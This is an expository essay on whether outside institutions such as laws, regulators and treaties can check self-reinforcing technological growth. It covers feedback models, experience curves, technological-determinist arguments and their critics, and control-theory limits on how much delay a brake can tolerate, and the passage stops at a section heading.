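# Whether outside institutions can check self-reinforcing technological change

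## What a self-reinforcing technological loop is, and what counts as an outside check

A self-reinforcing technological loop is a process in which the results of technical progress speed up later progress. For example, engineers design new computer chips on machines that run on the previous generation of chips. Solar panels get cheaper as factories make more of them, and people buy more at the lower price. An outside check is a norm, law or institution that restrains such a loop and is not funded, run or chosen by the people driving it. The question of whether such a check can slow, limit or stop a loop comes up in arms control, financial regulation, the control of dangerous chemicals and experiments, and lately the debate about AI systems that help build better AI systems.

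### Feedback that corrects and feedback that amplifies

Feedback occurs when the effect of a process acts back on the process. In negative feedback, the effect acts as a correction. For example, a thermostat switches the furnace on when the room gets colder than the set temperature and off when the room is warm again. In an essay on "leverage points" reprinted in the journal *Solutions*, the systems analyst Donella Meadows writes that any such system needs a goal, a device that detects departures from the goal, and a mechanism that responds.

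In positive feedback, a change has effects that push it further in the same direction, whether the result is good or bad. When a microphone is too near a loudspeaker, it picks up the speaker's sound, the amplifier makes that sound louder, and the cycle repeats until the room fills with a howl. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that even the howl builds up in steps. With the microphone 30 metres from the speaker, each step would take about a tenth of a second, the time sound needs to cross the gap. This interval is the loop delay. In technology, it is the time from one improvement to its effect on the next, and it can be months or years.

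The idea of a self-reinforcing loop owes much to Magoroh Maruyama's *The Second Cybernetics* (1963). Cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems, had until then concentrated on systems like thermostats, which correct deviations. Maruyama described "deviation-amplifying" processes, in which a small accidental "kick" grows into a large difference. His best example is a uniform agricultural plain. One farmer settles at a spot by chance, others follow, somebody opens a tool shop, and the settlement grows into a village and eventually a city. A historian would find no geographical cause for the city's position, because any other spot would have done as well. The example is relevant to anyone who wants to restrain a technology, because the future city's location is easy to change while the plain has only one farm.

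### Three ways a technological loop closes

A technological loop reinforces itself most directly when tools are used to improve tools. In *Is Technology Moving Too Fast?*, Stewart Brand (2000) contrasted computers and biotechnology with the telephone, the car, television and jet travel. He argued that the older technologies accelerated for a while and then settled down because buyers came to favor products that stayed the same, whereas each new generation of chips is immediately used to design the next.

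Another way runs through price. The regularity behind it is the experience curve, or Wright's law, after the aerospace engineer Theodore Paul Wright, who described it in 1936: unit cost falls by a fixed share each time the total number of units ever made doubles. At 20% per doubling, a product that costs $100 after the first thousand units costs $80 after two thousand, $64 after four thousand and about $51 after eight thousand. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* gives 20% as the average of several studies of solar panels. Between 1976 and 2019 installed capacity went through about 21 doublings, and the price fell from $106 to $0.38 per watt. (Those endpoints on their own imply a steeper fall, nearer 24% per doubling. The article's endnote gets 19.3% from them, through a slip in the last step of the arithmetic.)

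The curve becomes a loop when the lower price opens up new uses, because the new buyers then add to the total. Most products do not follow such a curve. Our World in Data lists bicycles, fridges and coal power plants as products that do not get exponentially cheaper as output grows, and *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) finds the effect in photovoltaics but not in nuclear energy.

Prices and sales would also move together if costs fell for some reason other than production and buyers responded to the lower prices. This matters for an outside check because a limit on sales would slow the fall in cost only if production drives it. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) explain in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* that the data rarely separate the two explanations, because output has mostly grown exponentially while cost fell exponentially. The Second World War offers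 a clearer case, since armies ordered weapons because of the war and not because weapons had become cheap. Our World in Data reports that François Lafond, Diana Greenwald and Doyne Farmer found that prices fell as wartime production grew, then fell more slowly again once demand shrank. That favours production as the cause, though Baumgärtner and Farmer note that there are still strong dissenters.

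Finally, rivals can form a loop by responding to each other. Maruyama gives an example from biology. Predators eat the moths they can see, so the better-camouflaged moths survive. The sharper-eyed predators then eat best, and both abilities improve generation after generation. He puts international conflicts in the same class. Such a loop can escalate without anyone wanting it to, as long as each side responds to the other's last move.

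### How strong a loop is

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, remark that most technologies arguably have feedback of some sort, so the presence of a loop says little until one knows its strength. Economists often write the growth of a technology as

dA/dt = cA^φ

where A is the level of the technology, dA/dt is the speed at which that level rises, c is a positive constant and φ (the Greek letter phi) measures the feedback. A level 1% higher makes progress about φ% faster. Ord uses the same equation with another letter, and it goes back to a growth model by Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*.

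What φ means is easiest to see from the doubling time, the time in which the quantity doubles. Suppose that the first doubling takes ten years. The equation then gives:

| φ | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years | the same amount every year, no feedback |
| ½ | 10 years | 14 years | 20 years | a larger amount every year, but slower than exponential |
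| 1 | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years | exponential |
| 2 | 10 years | 5 years | 2.5 years | faster than exponential |

So when φ is below 1, a loop can reinforce itself even as its proportional growth rate falls. When φ is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant, but a small change in φ would end this. When φ is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. In the bottom row, infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years, which Ord takes as a sign that the equation must stop describing reality before then. He also shows that if every cycle of the loop takes at least some fixed minimum time, growth may outpace every exponential but cannot reach infinity at any date.

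Measured values are mostly low. Cunningham and colleagues report that the figure is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors because ideas get harder to find. Steady growth in those industries has needed ever more research effort. In Jones's model, the long-run growth rate therefore depends on factors outside the research process, such as population growth.

But the inputs may themselves belong to a loop. If better products bring in more revenue, and the revenue pays for more research, then improvement returns by a second route. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* gives a condition for a model with technology and capital: growth can run away although technology's own exponent is below 1, provided that the exponents on technology and on capital add up to more than 1. In the simpler case of one accumulating technology, Cunningham and colleagues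 multiply the strengths of the links along each route and then add up the routes. If 1% more capability brings 0.5% more revenue, and 1% more revenue makes progress 0.6% faster, that route contributes 0.3 to the total. It follows that halving any one link halves the whole route, wherever on the route the link is. (A related measure, the reproduction number, is how much further improvement one unit of improvement causes.)

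### Why most loops level off anyway

An unchecked self-reinforcing loop would eventually destroy the system it belongs to, and Meadows says this is why unchecked loops are so rare. Usually something slows the loop first. An influenza epidemic, for example, slows down when most people have already had the disease.

Ord shows that subtracting a small second term from exponential growth barely changes the early part of the curve. The equation becomes dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where k is the initial growth rate and K is the ceiling. When A is a hundredth of K, the second term cancels only 1% of the first, so the curve is hard to tell from an exponential. It cancels half when A is half of K and all of it when A reaches K, which produces an S-curve. The second term is an example of damping, a force against growth that strengthens as the process grows.

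Renewable energy faces several such limits. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that at present growth rates, solar and wind power would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so deployment has to slow down before then. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper per year since 1980, but the rest of the investment, including installation and permits, has not become cheaper in almost three decades. Extrapolating both trends gives a minimum cost for wind power of about $35 per megawatt-hour, which better turbines cannot lower. Algorithms can also have limits. Cunningham and colleagues note that software already running at half its maximum efficiency can improve by at most a factor of two.

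Saturation makes it harder to tell whether an outside check worked. If a technology slows down after a law comes into force, it may already have been close to its ceiling, and nobody can observe the path it would have taken without the law. Checks are still needed, because the ceiling may be well above the level at which harm begins, as when an epidemic ends only because too few people are left to infect.

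### Delaying, dampening, capping, redirecting, stopping

An outside check can delay, dampen, cap, redirect or stop a technology's growth. A technology that doubles every two years grows sixteenfold in eight. A one-year pause delays that growth without changing its later rate, so the technology reaches about elevenfold after eight years. A tax or quota that stretches the doubling time to four years dampens growth to fourfold over the same period. A cap sets a level, say tenfold, that the technology may not pass however fast it gets there. A rule against one design or use redirects growth into others, possibly without slowing it. A ban that works stops growth. Ord lists several of these kinds of restraint for AI research that speeds itself up, including monthly speed limits, enforced pauses at set levels and bans on particular approaches.

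A check that succeeds at one aim may fail at another. A pause that everybody obeys for its full year works as a delay but achieves nothing as a cap. Meadows mentions Los Angeles, where decades of very strict standards had left the air less dirty but not clean. That is a failure if the aim was clean air and a partial success if it was less pollution. She also mentions fisheries, where traditional controls worked as a cap until sonar and drift nets let a few boats catch the last fish. She generally prefers weakening the loop itself to building up a counterforce, because slower growth gives all the other corrections time to work.

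### What makes a check "outside"

Whether a check is outside the loop depends on who funds it, who runs it, and who can rewrite or abolish it. If those are the people who drive the loop, the check is inside. This matters because a successful loop brings its drivers money and influence, so a check that depends on them is likely to weaken just when the loop is strongest.

A company's own safety policy meets none of the criteria for an outside check, because the company's managers write it, its employees apply it, and the managers can change it. It may still restrain the company, sometimes more tightly than any law does, and Ord lists company policies alongside legislation and industry practice as possible restraints. But it holds only as long as the company is willing to accept the disadvantages of following it. If a statute obliges the company to keep to its policy and gives an authority the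 power to punish breaches, the statute is the outside check, rather than the policy.

Moore's law began as an observation by Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. From the 1990s the semiconductor industry also planned for it, in joint roadmaps that set out years ahead what chips, materials and manufacturing equipment would have to achieve for the doubling to continue. An equipment maker could then invest in a new machine with some confidence that chip makers would be ready for it. To that extent Moore's law was a coordinated loop, in which a forecast guided the investment that made it come true, though it is hard to say how much of the pace came from the coordination. The roadmap was a norm that set a tempo, but it was not an outside check, because the industry wrote it to keep the doubling going. Still, agreement among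 people seems to have had some part in the pace, alongside physics. This fits Brand's view that the new technologies "may be self-accelerating, but they are not self-determining."

When a state both funds and regulates a technology, it makes sense to assess each public body separately. A ministry that pays for a research programme helps to drive the loop. A regulator in the same government can be outside the loop if neither the ministry nor the firms it pays can set the regulator's budget, choose its head or overrule its decisions. In an arms race the government drives the loop, so an outside check has to come from a body further removed, such as a court, a treaty partner or an independent legislature. Whether a body is outside the loop can also change over time. Meadows observes that when wealthy people get a government to weaken the taxes that limit their advantage, the government stops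 restraining the loop and becomes part of it.

A church or a bloc of voters that condemns a technology counts as an outside check in this sense, because it upholds a norm that the makers did not choose. Customers who merely lose interest belong under saturation instead, although Brand thought that fatigue with novelty might slow technology down considerably.

An institution can also check a loop without forbidding anything, by withdrawing support the loop depends on. Many loops depend on the state: patents keep copiers away while a firm recovers its research costs, public money pays for early research and first orders, and the law may shield producers from some of their liability. The wartime figures on weapons show the effect of losing such support, though no one intended it. Military orders were cut after 1945, and prices then fell more slowly. Withdrawing support works only while the loop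 still needs it. When solar panels cost $106 per watt, they depended on the few buyers willing to pay that much, so a government that was one of them had some power over the technology's future. At $0.38 per watt, there are buyers nearly everywhere, and losing any one of them matters much less.

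## The argument that outside control must fail, and its critics

Since the 1950s several writers have argued that nothing outside technological progress can hold it back for long. Their reasons differ, and none of them relies on all of these reasons, but together they amount to an argument with five premises and a conclusion:

1. Technical progress feeds on its own output.
2. Institutions react more slowly than the process grows.
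3. Whoever restrains the process loses to those who do not.
4. When a rule blocks an activity, the activity moves to where the rule does not apply.
5. The process reshapes the institutions that ought to restrain it.
6. Therefore outside checks can only delay the process.

The conclusion is about every outside check there could be, which makes it much stronger than the observation that checks often fail.

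### Progress that feeds on itself

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul put the first premise most starkly in *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954. By "technique" he meant any method that people adopt for its efficiency, including office routines and propaganda as well as machines. He wrote that technique augments itself, because an advance in one field supplies the means for advances in others, and so many people add small improvements that hardly anything depends on a particular inventor. His two laws were that technical progress is irreversible within a given civilization, and that it grows geometrically, by multiplication rather than addition. The second law is too strong, since Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback within most industries is too weak to produce geometric growth.

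In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, the English philosopher Nick Land makes a similar claim about capitalism. He writes that commerce and industry excite each other in a runaway process, and that mankind is its "temporary host, not its master." He doesn't estimate how strong the feedback is.

In *What is Social Acceleration?*, a chapter of his book *Social Acceleration*, the German sociologist Hartmut Rosa separates three things that people tend to lump together. Machines get faster, with the top speed of travel on Earth rising from about 15 kilometres per hour to well over 1,000. Society also changes faster, as people switch jobs, homes and partners more often. And the pace of life rises, because people fit more activities into a day. In Rosa's theory, these form a circle in which new technology speeds up social change, people who have to keep up run short of time, and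 they then look for technology that saves time.

Rosa points out that one link in this circle is not automatic. A machine that does a job in half the time leaves its owner with more free time, unless the owner does at least twice as much. In practice people have tended to use up the time saved. Rosa cites a 1975 American study of 2,406 people, in which owners of dishwashers spent a minute a day more at home than people without one, and owners of washing machines four minutes more. (This is weak evidence, since households with more washing to do may be more likely to buy the machine.) If the circle closes only because people turn saved time into more activity, a law could in principle act on that link, for example by limiting working hours. But Rosa doubts that wanting a slower life is enough. In a conversation published as Torres and Rosa (2021), he calls acceleration a structural requirement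 of modern capitalist societies, which have to grow and innovate every year just to maintain their institutions.

### The same description with opposite wishes

Ellul feared the process he described, whereas Land welcomes it. In his blog post *Re-accelerationism*, Land names "uncompensated cybernetic runaway" as the goal of the position he sets out. According to Robin Mackay and Armen Avanessian in *#ACCELERATE#*, an anthology of accelerationist writings, the French thinker Jacques Camatte believed that capital had become independent of human will and concluded that people could only "leave this world".

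Whether people want or fear a runaway has no bearing on whether one is happening. The distinction is especially important with Land, who is consistent about what he wants but much less so about the facts. In "Teleoplexy", an essay in Mackay and Avanessian's anthology, he compares politics with a governor, the device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. He expects regulation, or the "controlled explosion", to be the typical business of modern civilization, because explosions are dangerous and rarely last. He goes further in the blog post *Re-accelerationism*, where he writes that capitalism has acquired "an ever more perfectly weighted decelerator", meaning progressive institutions, which gradually drains the economy's momentum. He deplores this brake but does not doubt that it works. But in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction* he speaks of "a brake failure" and thinks that any decision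 would now take too long. An admirer of Land's early work who reposted *Re-accelerationism* calls the brake "shockingly effective" in an added commentary. So even people who want the runaway do not agree that it is under way.

### How growth escapes a check

Rosa is the main source for the premise that institutions are too slow. According to Bart Zantvoort's summary on the blog of the *Journal of the History of Ideas*, Rosa holds that deliberative democracy takes time, and that technology and the economy now change too fast for it to manage them. In the interview *Acceleration and Resonance*, Rosa uses "desynchronisation" for the mismatches that arise when structures change too fast for people to understand them and plan.

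This claim is about whole societies, while an outside check usually deals with one technology. The check's success then depends on how long the institution takes to react compared with that technology's doubling time, which varies a great deal from case to case. *A Marxist heresy?*, a review essay in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, also criticises left-wing followers of Land for confusing speeding up with steering. A fast car can be easier to steer than a slow oil tanker. The British scholar David Collingridge saw lack of knowledge as the main difficulty, because by the time people know what is wrong with a technology, it has become hard to change.

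The premise about rivals appears in the political scientist Allan Dafoe's account, in which military and economic competition favours societies with more powerful technology. Matthijs Maas, a researcher on the governance of technology, grants in *No True Scotland* that farming states tended to outcompete their pastoral neighbours, but he warns of survivorship bias. If historians study mainly the societies that lasted, they will be tempted to credit whatever technology those societies had. Technologically stronger states also fell to peoples who lacked their tools, as some did to the Sea Peoples at the end of the Bronze Age. Even where the premise is right, it applies only to a rival that holds back alone, so it is not an argument against a restraint that binds all the rivals at once.

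None of these writers offers much evidence that activity moves to get around every rule. Land comes closest in "Teleoplexy", where he doubts that official statistics can track productive equipment in private homes, such as computers and 3D printers. Regulators would struggle to restrain the use of equipment they cannot count. But one can try to measure the share of an activity that moves elsewhere, and it may be anything from nearly all to nearly none.

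The American political theorist Langdon Winner developed the premise that technology reshapes the institutions around it. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977) he describes "reverse adaptation", or "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means." One of his examples is the American college entrance examination, which consisted of multiple-choice questions because computers could score them. Pupils practised for these questions, and people began to worry that elementary writing skills were deteriorating because no test measured them. Schools that had set out to educate pupils came to aim for good test results instead. A safety regulator could change in the same way, at first asking whether a plant was safe and after some years asking only whether it had passed the industry's standard tests.

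Winner writes that nobody claims technology has broken free of human wants altogether. He compares it to a car that still has a driver, though the relationship between the two has become "problematic". Even Ellul, as Winner reads him, thought that technique advances only by satisfying social needs. Winner also allows that people might make "heroic efforts" to keep the standards of technology out of the rest of life, though he finds it hard to imagine them succeeding in the long run. Reverse adaptation is thus a plausible tendency, but showing that regulators always give way would require finding it in actual regulators, including those with independent funding and staff.

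### "Eventually" is not "soon"

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes the technological completion conjecture, which is roughly that humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases. People sometimes take this as proof that restraint is futile. The conjecture resembles the premise that activity moves around any rule, but over a longer period, since if one society declines a technology, another will sooner or later take it up.

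If the conjecture is true and development continues, a check can delay a capability only for a finite time. The conjecture puts no upper limit on that delay, which could be five years or two hundred. "Eventually developed somewhere" therefore does not imply "cannot be slowed for decades". The conjecture is also about whether a capability is developed, not how widely people use it. A few working prototypes might satisfy it, even if a law kept the technology out of general use forever.

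Bostrom himself thought restraint could be worthwhile. He pointed out that development might stop, and that even if every capability is eventually developed, it matters when, by whom and in what circumstances. He therefore recommended holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them.

The economic historian Karl Polanyi had made a related point about the enclosure of land in England. In *The Great Transformation* (1944) he discusses the laws that Tudor and early Stuart governments passed to stop landlords from turning cropland into sheep pasture. The laws did not prevent enclosure in the end, and later historians dismissed them as useless. Polanyi replied that they had slowed it down, and that the pace of the change determined whether the people who lost their land could adjust. On this view, "can only delay" is a weak objection, because delay was most of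 what those people needed. A delay can also become permanent if a substitute arrives in the meantime and nobody wants the old technology any more.

### Societies that pushed back

Polanyi argued that as markets expanded in the nineteenth century to take in labour, land and money, societies protected themselves with factory laws, trade unions, tariffs and central banks. He called this pattern the double movement. In Britain, for example, the Ten Hours Act of 1847 limited the working day of women and young people in textile mills. According to Polanyi, nobody planned this countermovement as a whole, and different groups responded to the harms they noticed. Britain, Bismarck's Germany, France and Austria-Hungary all passed laws on factory conditions, public health and similar matters, though their governments had little else in common.

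This history is hard for the pessimists to explain. These states were rivals, and for most of the century no treaty obliged them to protect their workers, yet they did so and kept industrialising. The spread of markets itself provoked the resistance, so the check grew stronger as the process did, whereas Ellul and Winner's arguments suggest that institutions would adapt to the process. This damping came from outside the firms that drove the growth.

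Still, the factory laws changed the conditions of mechanisation without trying to stop it, so they are better evidence that a society can redirect a process than that it can cap one. Polanyi also thought that protection did serious harm because it interfered with the market's ability to regulate itself. He traced the breakdown of the 1930s, including the rise of fascism, partly to the strain between protection and the self-regulating market.

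The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied the guidance of nuclear missiles, a technology that looks much more as if it ran by itself. The first American intercontinental missiles, around 1960, could be expected to miss by about a mile, and the best ones of the 1980s by around a hundred metres. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), for which he interviewed many of the engineers, MacKenzie argues that this improvement was neither natural nor inevitable. It happened because certain laboratories championed inertial guidance, in which a missile works out its position from its own accelerations, and because parts of the US Air Force wanted to be able to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos. The US Navy at first meant its submarine missiles for retaliation against cities, which takes less precision, and put less effort into accuracy.

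Airlines used inertial instruments too. Once these drifted by no more than about a nautical mile per hour of flight, the airlines wanted them cheaper and more reliable rather than more accurate. Instruments based on the same physics therefore improved in different ways, depending on who was paying. MacKenzie describes such a trajectory as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Engineers and their sponsors expected accuracy to keep improving and invested accordingly, much as chip makers did with Moore's law.

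His findings are strong evidence against the idea that a technology can develop in only one way. They are less informative about outside checks. The airlines were customers with all the accuracy they needed, and the missiles did become accurate enough to threaten silos. According to the publisher's summary of *Does Technology Drive History?* (1994), a collection edited by Merritt Roe Smith, historians generally agree that technologies are "social products, susceptible to democratic controls." But social products can be hard to control. Arms races, for example, are entirely human creations, and governments have often found them hard to leave.

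### Explaining the exceptions away

If a law restrains a technology, a defender of the pessimistic argument can count the law as part of the self-reinforcing process, which needed some regulation to keep going. If the law fails, the defender can cite the failure as confirmation. An argument defended this way cannot be tested, because no event would count against it.

Land comes close to this in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction* when he writes that creative destruction is the whole of capitalism, apart from "its retardations, partial compensations, or inhibitions." Any check that works can be classed as one of these. He is more open in "Teleoplexy", where he allows that research might disconfirm the runaway he expects. He adds that a state or another powerful institution might abort it, for instance in the name of "friendly AI", or that a left-wing movement might take over the state to disrupt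 the runaway.

Maas describes another way to dismiss exceptions, the "no true Scotland" argument. When a critic points to a society that took an unusual technological path, the determinist answers that it was not a real technological civilization. Cahokia, for example, was a complex society in pre-Columbian North America that had no writing system. Someone who defines civilizations as societies with writing can claim that all civilizations arrive at writing, but this is true only by definition.

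A better reason for setting such cases aside is that industrial capitalism may have changed how technology develops. The economist Robert Heilbroner, whom Maas quotes, held that technical change follows a more predictable path where an "economic force field" guides it than it did in ancient China or Rome. Maas answers that scholars still disagree about whether coal, printing, population or a culture of improvement set off the Industrial Revolution, so the criterion does not settle which earlier technologies matter. He adds that slow-changing societies can be better places to study a single innovation, because its effects become clear before the next one arrives. These are good reasons to keep premodern cases in the record, but they do not refute Heilbroner's point. One can doubt every theory of the Industrial Revolution and still think that investment and competition have pushed technology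 harder since then. The premodern cases show that societies can take different paths, but not whether a modern state can hold back a technology that its rivals are buying.

The critics can make their own position untestable too. Somebody who credits every slowdown to a law will never come across a failed law, although many technologies level off without one. Both sides can avoid the problem by agreeing beforehand on what counts as an outside check and what result would change their minds. The following results would count against each step of the argument:

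| Step | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Progress feeds on its own output | Growth fades when the number of researchers and their funding stay constant |
| Institutions react too slowly | A restraint takes effect within one doubling time, or a rule from years earlier still holds when the technology reaches the limit |
| Whoever restrains it loses | A state or firm holds back alone for decades and keeps its position |
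| Activity moves round any rule | The worldwide total falls by nearly as much as the activity under the rule |
| The process reshapes its institutions | A regulator grows stricter while the industry it regulates grows richer |
| Checks can only delay | A technology that people once wanted stays away for good, even after the restraint has gone |

A single clear case in the last row would refute the claim that outside checks must fail, but it would not show how often they succeed. Estimating that would require a fair count of technologies that people could have built and did not, and such technologies are easy to overlook. Maas illustrates this with an example from the historian Benjamin Breen. In the second century, the Kushan built wooden towers at least 400 feet tall in what is now Peshawar. Lightning eventually burned them down completely, so modern reconstructions rely on guesswork. A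 technology that nobody built leaves even less evidence, so surveys of restrained technologies are likely to miss many cases.

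## How an outside brake acts on a growing process

Whether an institution reacts in time depends on how fast the technology doubles. If a process grows at a constant rate, control theory, the engineering study of how to keep machines and processes steady, gives the longest delay a brake can have and still hold the process at a chosen level.

### How much delay a brake can tolerate

Suppose that a water weed is spreading over a lake. The owner wants to keep some of it because fish shelter there, so a crew clears just enough each year to offset the growth at the desired level. Let x be the area of weed above that level. Left alone, this excess grows in proportion to itself, and extra clearing reduces it:

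dx/dt = px − u

Here dx/dt is how fast the excess changes, p is its growth rate, and u, the brake, is the extra area that the crew clears per year. The doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693, divided by p, so a growth rate of 0.0693 per year means a doubling time of ten years.

Suppose the extra clearing is proportional to the excess, so u = Kx, where K is the strength of the crew's response. If the crew has up-to-date maps, the equation becomes dx/dt = (p − K)x, and the excess shrinks toward zero whenever K is greater than p.

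With old maps it is harder. If the reaction delay is τ (the Greek letter tau), the crew clears K times the excess of τ years ago. As long as things change slowly, that old figure is about x − τ·dx/dt, which is today's excess minus what it has gained since. Putting this into the equation and collecting terms gives

(1 − Kτ) dx/dt = (p − K)x

K must still exceed p, because a weaker response would not stop the growth even without a delay. The right-hand side is then negative, so the excess shrinks only if 1 − Kτ is positive, which means K must be less than 1/τ. If K is much larger than 1/τ, the crew keeps clearing after the excess has gone, because the maps still show it. Then the crew stops for too long, and each swing is larger than the last. A value of K between p and 1/τ exists only if pτ is below 1.

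This derivation is approximate, but the exact condition is the same. Gündeş, Özbay and Özgüler (2007), in *PID controller synthesis for a class of unstable MIMO plants*, state that a proportional response can stabilise such a process if and only if the growth rate times the delay is below 1. The delay therefore has to be shorter than about 1.44 doubling times (1 divided by 0.693), which is 14.4 years for a process that doubles every ten years and 5.8 months for one that doubles every four months.

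An institution that only just meets the condition gains little, because the range of responses that work narrows as the delay grows. The exact equation gives these ranges:

| Delay in doubling times | Delay if the process doubles every 10 years | Delay if it doubles every 4 months | Values of K that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.225 | 2.3 years | 27 days | 1 to 9.4 times p |
| 0.72 | 7.2 years | 2.9 months | 1 to 2.5 times p |
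| 1.30 | 13 years | 5.2 months | 1 to 1.2 times p |
| 1.44 | 14.4 years | 5.8 months | none |

At a delay of 1.3 doubling times, an institution that misjudges the effect of its own measures by a fifth may fail to stop the growth or may set off swings. It also cannot make up for being late by responding more strongly. The lecture notes *Delay and delay margin* work through an example in which a tenfold stronger response cuts the delay the system can tolerate from about 3.5 seconds to 0.3.

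### Cleverer responses and practical margins

The crew could also consider how fast the weed was spreading when the map was made, which is a clue to what has happened since. With responses of this kind, Gündeş and her co-authors could stabilise the process for values of pτ up to about 1.38, a delay of about two doubling times.

*On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants* (Middleton and Miller, 2007) proves that the tolerable delay is limited for a much larger class of responses, called linear and time-invariant. In this class, the reaction doubles when the observed excess doubles, and the same observations lead to the same reaction in any year, but the response can otherwise be as complex as one likes. *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist, 2018) gives the formula for the limit. For a process like the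 weed, it is 2/p, where p is the growth rate. That is about 2.9 doubling times, or 29 years for the slower process and 11.5 months for the faster one.

In theory, this bound can be avoided. It applies to a response that must work for every delay from zero up to the maximum, so someone who knew the delay and the growth rate exactly could calculate the present state from the old map. Middleton and Miller also cite earlier proofs that a response whose strength varies over time can tolerate any delay. Regulators can make little use of either method, because they know neither the delay nor the growth rate exactly. In an example Middleton and Miller worked out, the controllers that came close to the bound also had such poor safety margins that a small error in the model could make them fail.

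Engineers therefore leave a much larger margin. In the lecture "Respect the Unstable", the control engineer Gunter Stein (2003) describes the X-29, an experimental American aircraft with forward-swept wings. Its designers made it unstable because an unstable aircraft can be more efficient and agile. At some speeds an upward or downward tilt of the nose would double in about an eighth of a second, too fast for a pilot to correct without a computer. Stein's rule of thumb is that the controls should work reliably up to frequencies at least ten times the rate at which the aircraft diverges. On the X-29, the figure was less than seven times. Several design teams failed to find a controller that met the usual military safety margins, and the aircraft flew only under a special exemption.

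Stein explains the failure with a kind of conservation law, comparing the designer to a ditch digger who can move dirt but never get rid of it. Feedback that makes a system less sensitive to some disturbances makes it more sensitive to others, and in an unstable system the increases outweigh the reductions.

Casella (2020), in *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled on the basis of daily test reports?*, modelled the first outbreaks in China, Italy, France and the UK, and asked whether a government could steer the number of infections by tightening and loosening restrictions as test reports came in. The government would have to do this without knowing how much each restriction affected transmission. One estimate at the time put the effect of a lockdown anywhere between 10% and 80%. Casella calculated that robust steering would need a total delay below 0.225 doubling times. The actual delay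 was 9 to 12 days, and cases were doubling every 4.3 to 5.8 days before the lockdowns, so the delay exceeded 1.7 doubling times in all four countries, at least seven times his limit. *Planning interventions in a controlled pandemic* (2022) similarly finds, using another epidemic model, that restrictions on mobility become unstable if the feedback takes too long compared with the time people remain infectious.

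### Blunt brakes and weaker aims

A cruder policy could work despite the same delay. Casella found that a government can suppress an outbreak if it acts early and imposes restrictions strict enough that each infected person infects fewer than one other. It then has no need to steer. In Italy, by his estimates, the reproduction number had already fallen from 4 to 2.5 under partial restrictions, and the lockdown cut it to about 0.8. A brake of this kind lowers the growth rate itself:

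dx/dt = (p − c)x

where c is the amount that the measure takes off the growth rate. If c is greater than p, the process shrinks, whatever its size. The government doesn't need to know x to make the brake strong enough, because the restrictions apply to every infection and the brake grows along with the outbreak. But it does pay for the delay once, while the measure takes effect. In Casella's model the number of active cases in Italy peaked at 8 times the number reported when the lockdown began, and in France at 10 times, partly because patients stayed ill for about a month. A government facing the Italian outbreak therefore had to act before its intensive-care wards were an eighth full.

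If c is smaller than p, the process slows down without stopping. Slowing a process is a weaker aim than holding it at a level, and it remains possible however long the delay. A law that halves the growth rate stretches a ten-year doubling time to twenty years whether parliament takes one year or ten to pass it, although the technology will grow further during the longer wait. The condition that pτ must be below 1 applies to an institution that keeps adjusting its brake to hold a process at a chosen level. Many outside checks are not adjusted in this way. A ban on new plants, for instance, stays the same however many plants already exist.

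The delay limits apply to linear processes, whose growth rate is the same at every size, and societies are not linear. When φ, the feedback exponent in the growth equation, is 2 and the first doubling takes ten years, the longest delay at which a proportional brake can still work is ten years at the start of the first doubling, five at the start of the second and 2.5 at the start of the third. An agency that needs seven years to react would be fast enough at first but too slow one doubling later. When φ is below 1, the agency has more time to react as the technology grows.

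People also respond on their own. In China and France, the growth of cases slowed before the lockdowns could have had any effect, and Casella thinks fear of the disease may have been the reason. He adds that his limit hasn't been proved for every possible policy. A government facing a delay of 1.5 doubling times can therefore still succeed, but it will have to rely on something other than adjusting its policy to the latest figures, such as a forecast, a rule made in advance or a measure strong enough to need no fine-tuning.

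### When the brake has a maximum strength

A crew can only clear so much weed. If it can remove at most U hectares a year, then even at full effort the weed keeps growing unless px is less than U. In this case x means the whole area of weed, since the crew's whole effort counts. The crew can therefore hold the weed only while

x < U/p

If a weed spreads by 7% a year, doubling about every ten years, a crew that can clear 7 hectares a year can contain it up to a limit of 100 hectares. At 80 hectares the weed gains 5.6 hectares a year, so the crew can push it back. At 110 hectares it gains 7.7, and the crew falls further behind every year, although it works just as hard. Unchecked, the weed grows from 80 hectares to the limit in a little over three years. If it doubled every four months, and the crew were enlarged to keep the limit at 100 hectares, the same unchecked growth would take only about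 six weeks.

Because of the delay, the owner has to call the crew before the weed reaches this limit. If the crew needs three doubling times to get to work, the weed grows eightfold in the meantime, so the owner has to call when it covers no more than an eighth of the area the crew can handle.

Stein says that no brake of limited strength can stabilise an unstable system from every starting point, because a large enough disturbance will always carry the system out of reach. He adds that the same is true of a brake with unlimited strength that takes time to build up. In simulations of the X-29, the controls coped with small commands from the pilot, but a slightly larger command pushed the control surfaces to their maximum speed, and the aircraft went out of control. Press reports that Stein cites blamed a limit of this kind for the February 1989 crash of a prototype of the Gripen, a Swedish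 fighter that was also unstable by design.

A brake's effect depends on whether its strength is a fixed amount or a share of the process. An inspectorate with staff for fifty examinations a year has a fixed ceiling, U, which it can raise only as fast as it can train examiners. A 20% sales tax takes in more as sales grow, so it has no such ceiling, though it may be too low to stop the growth. When the ceiling is the weak point, a brake that would have been strong enough at the start can become too weak if it is delayed, and it will stay too weak unless it gets more resources.

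### Why a nuclear reactor is controllable

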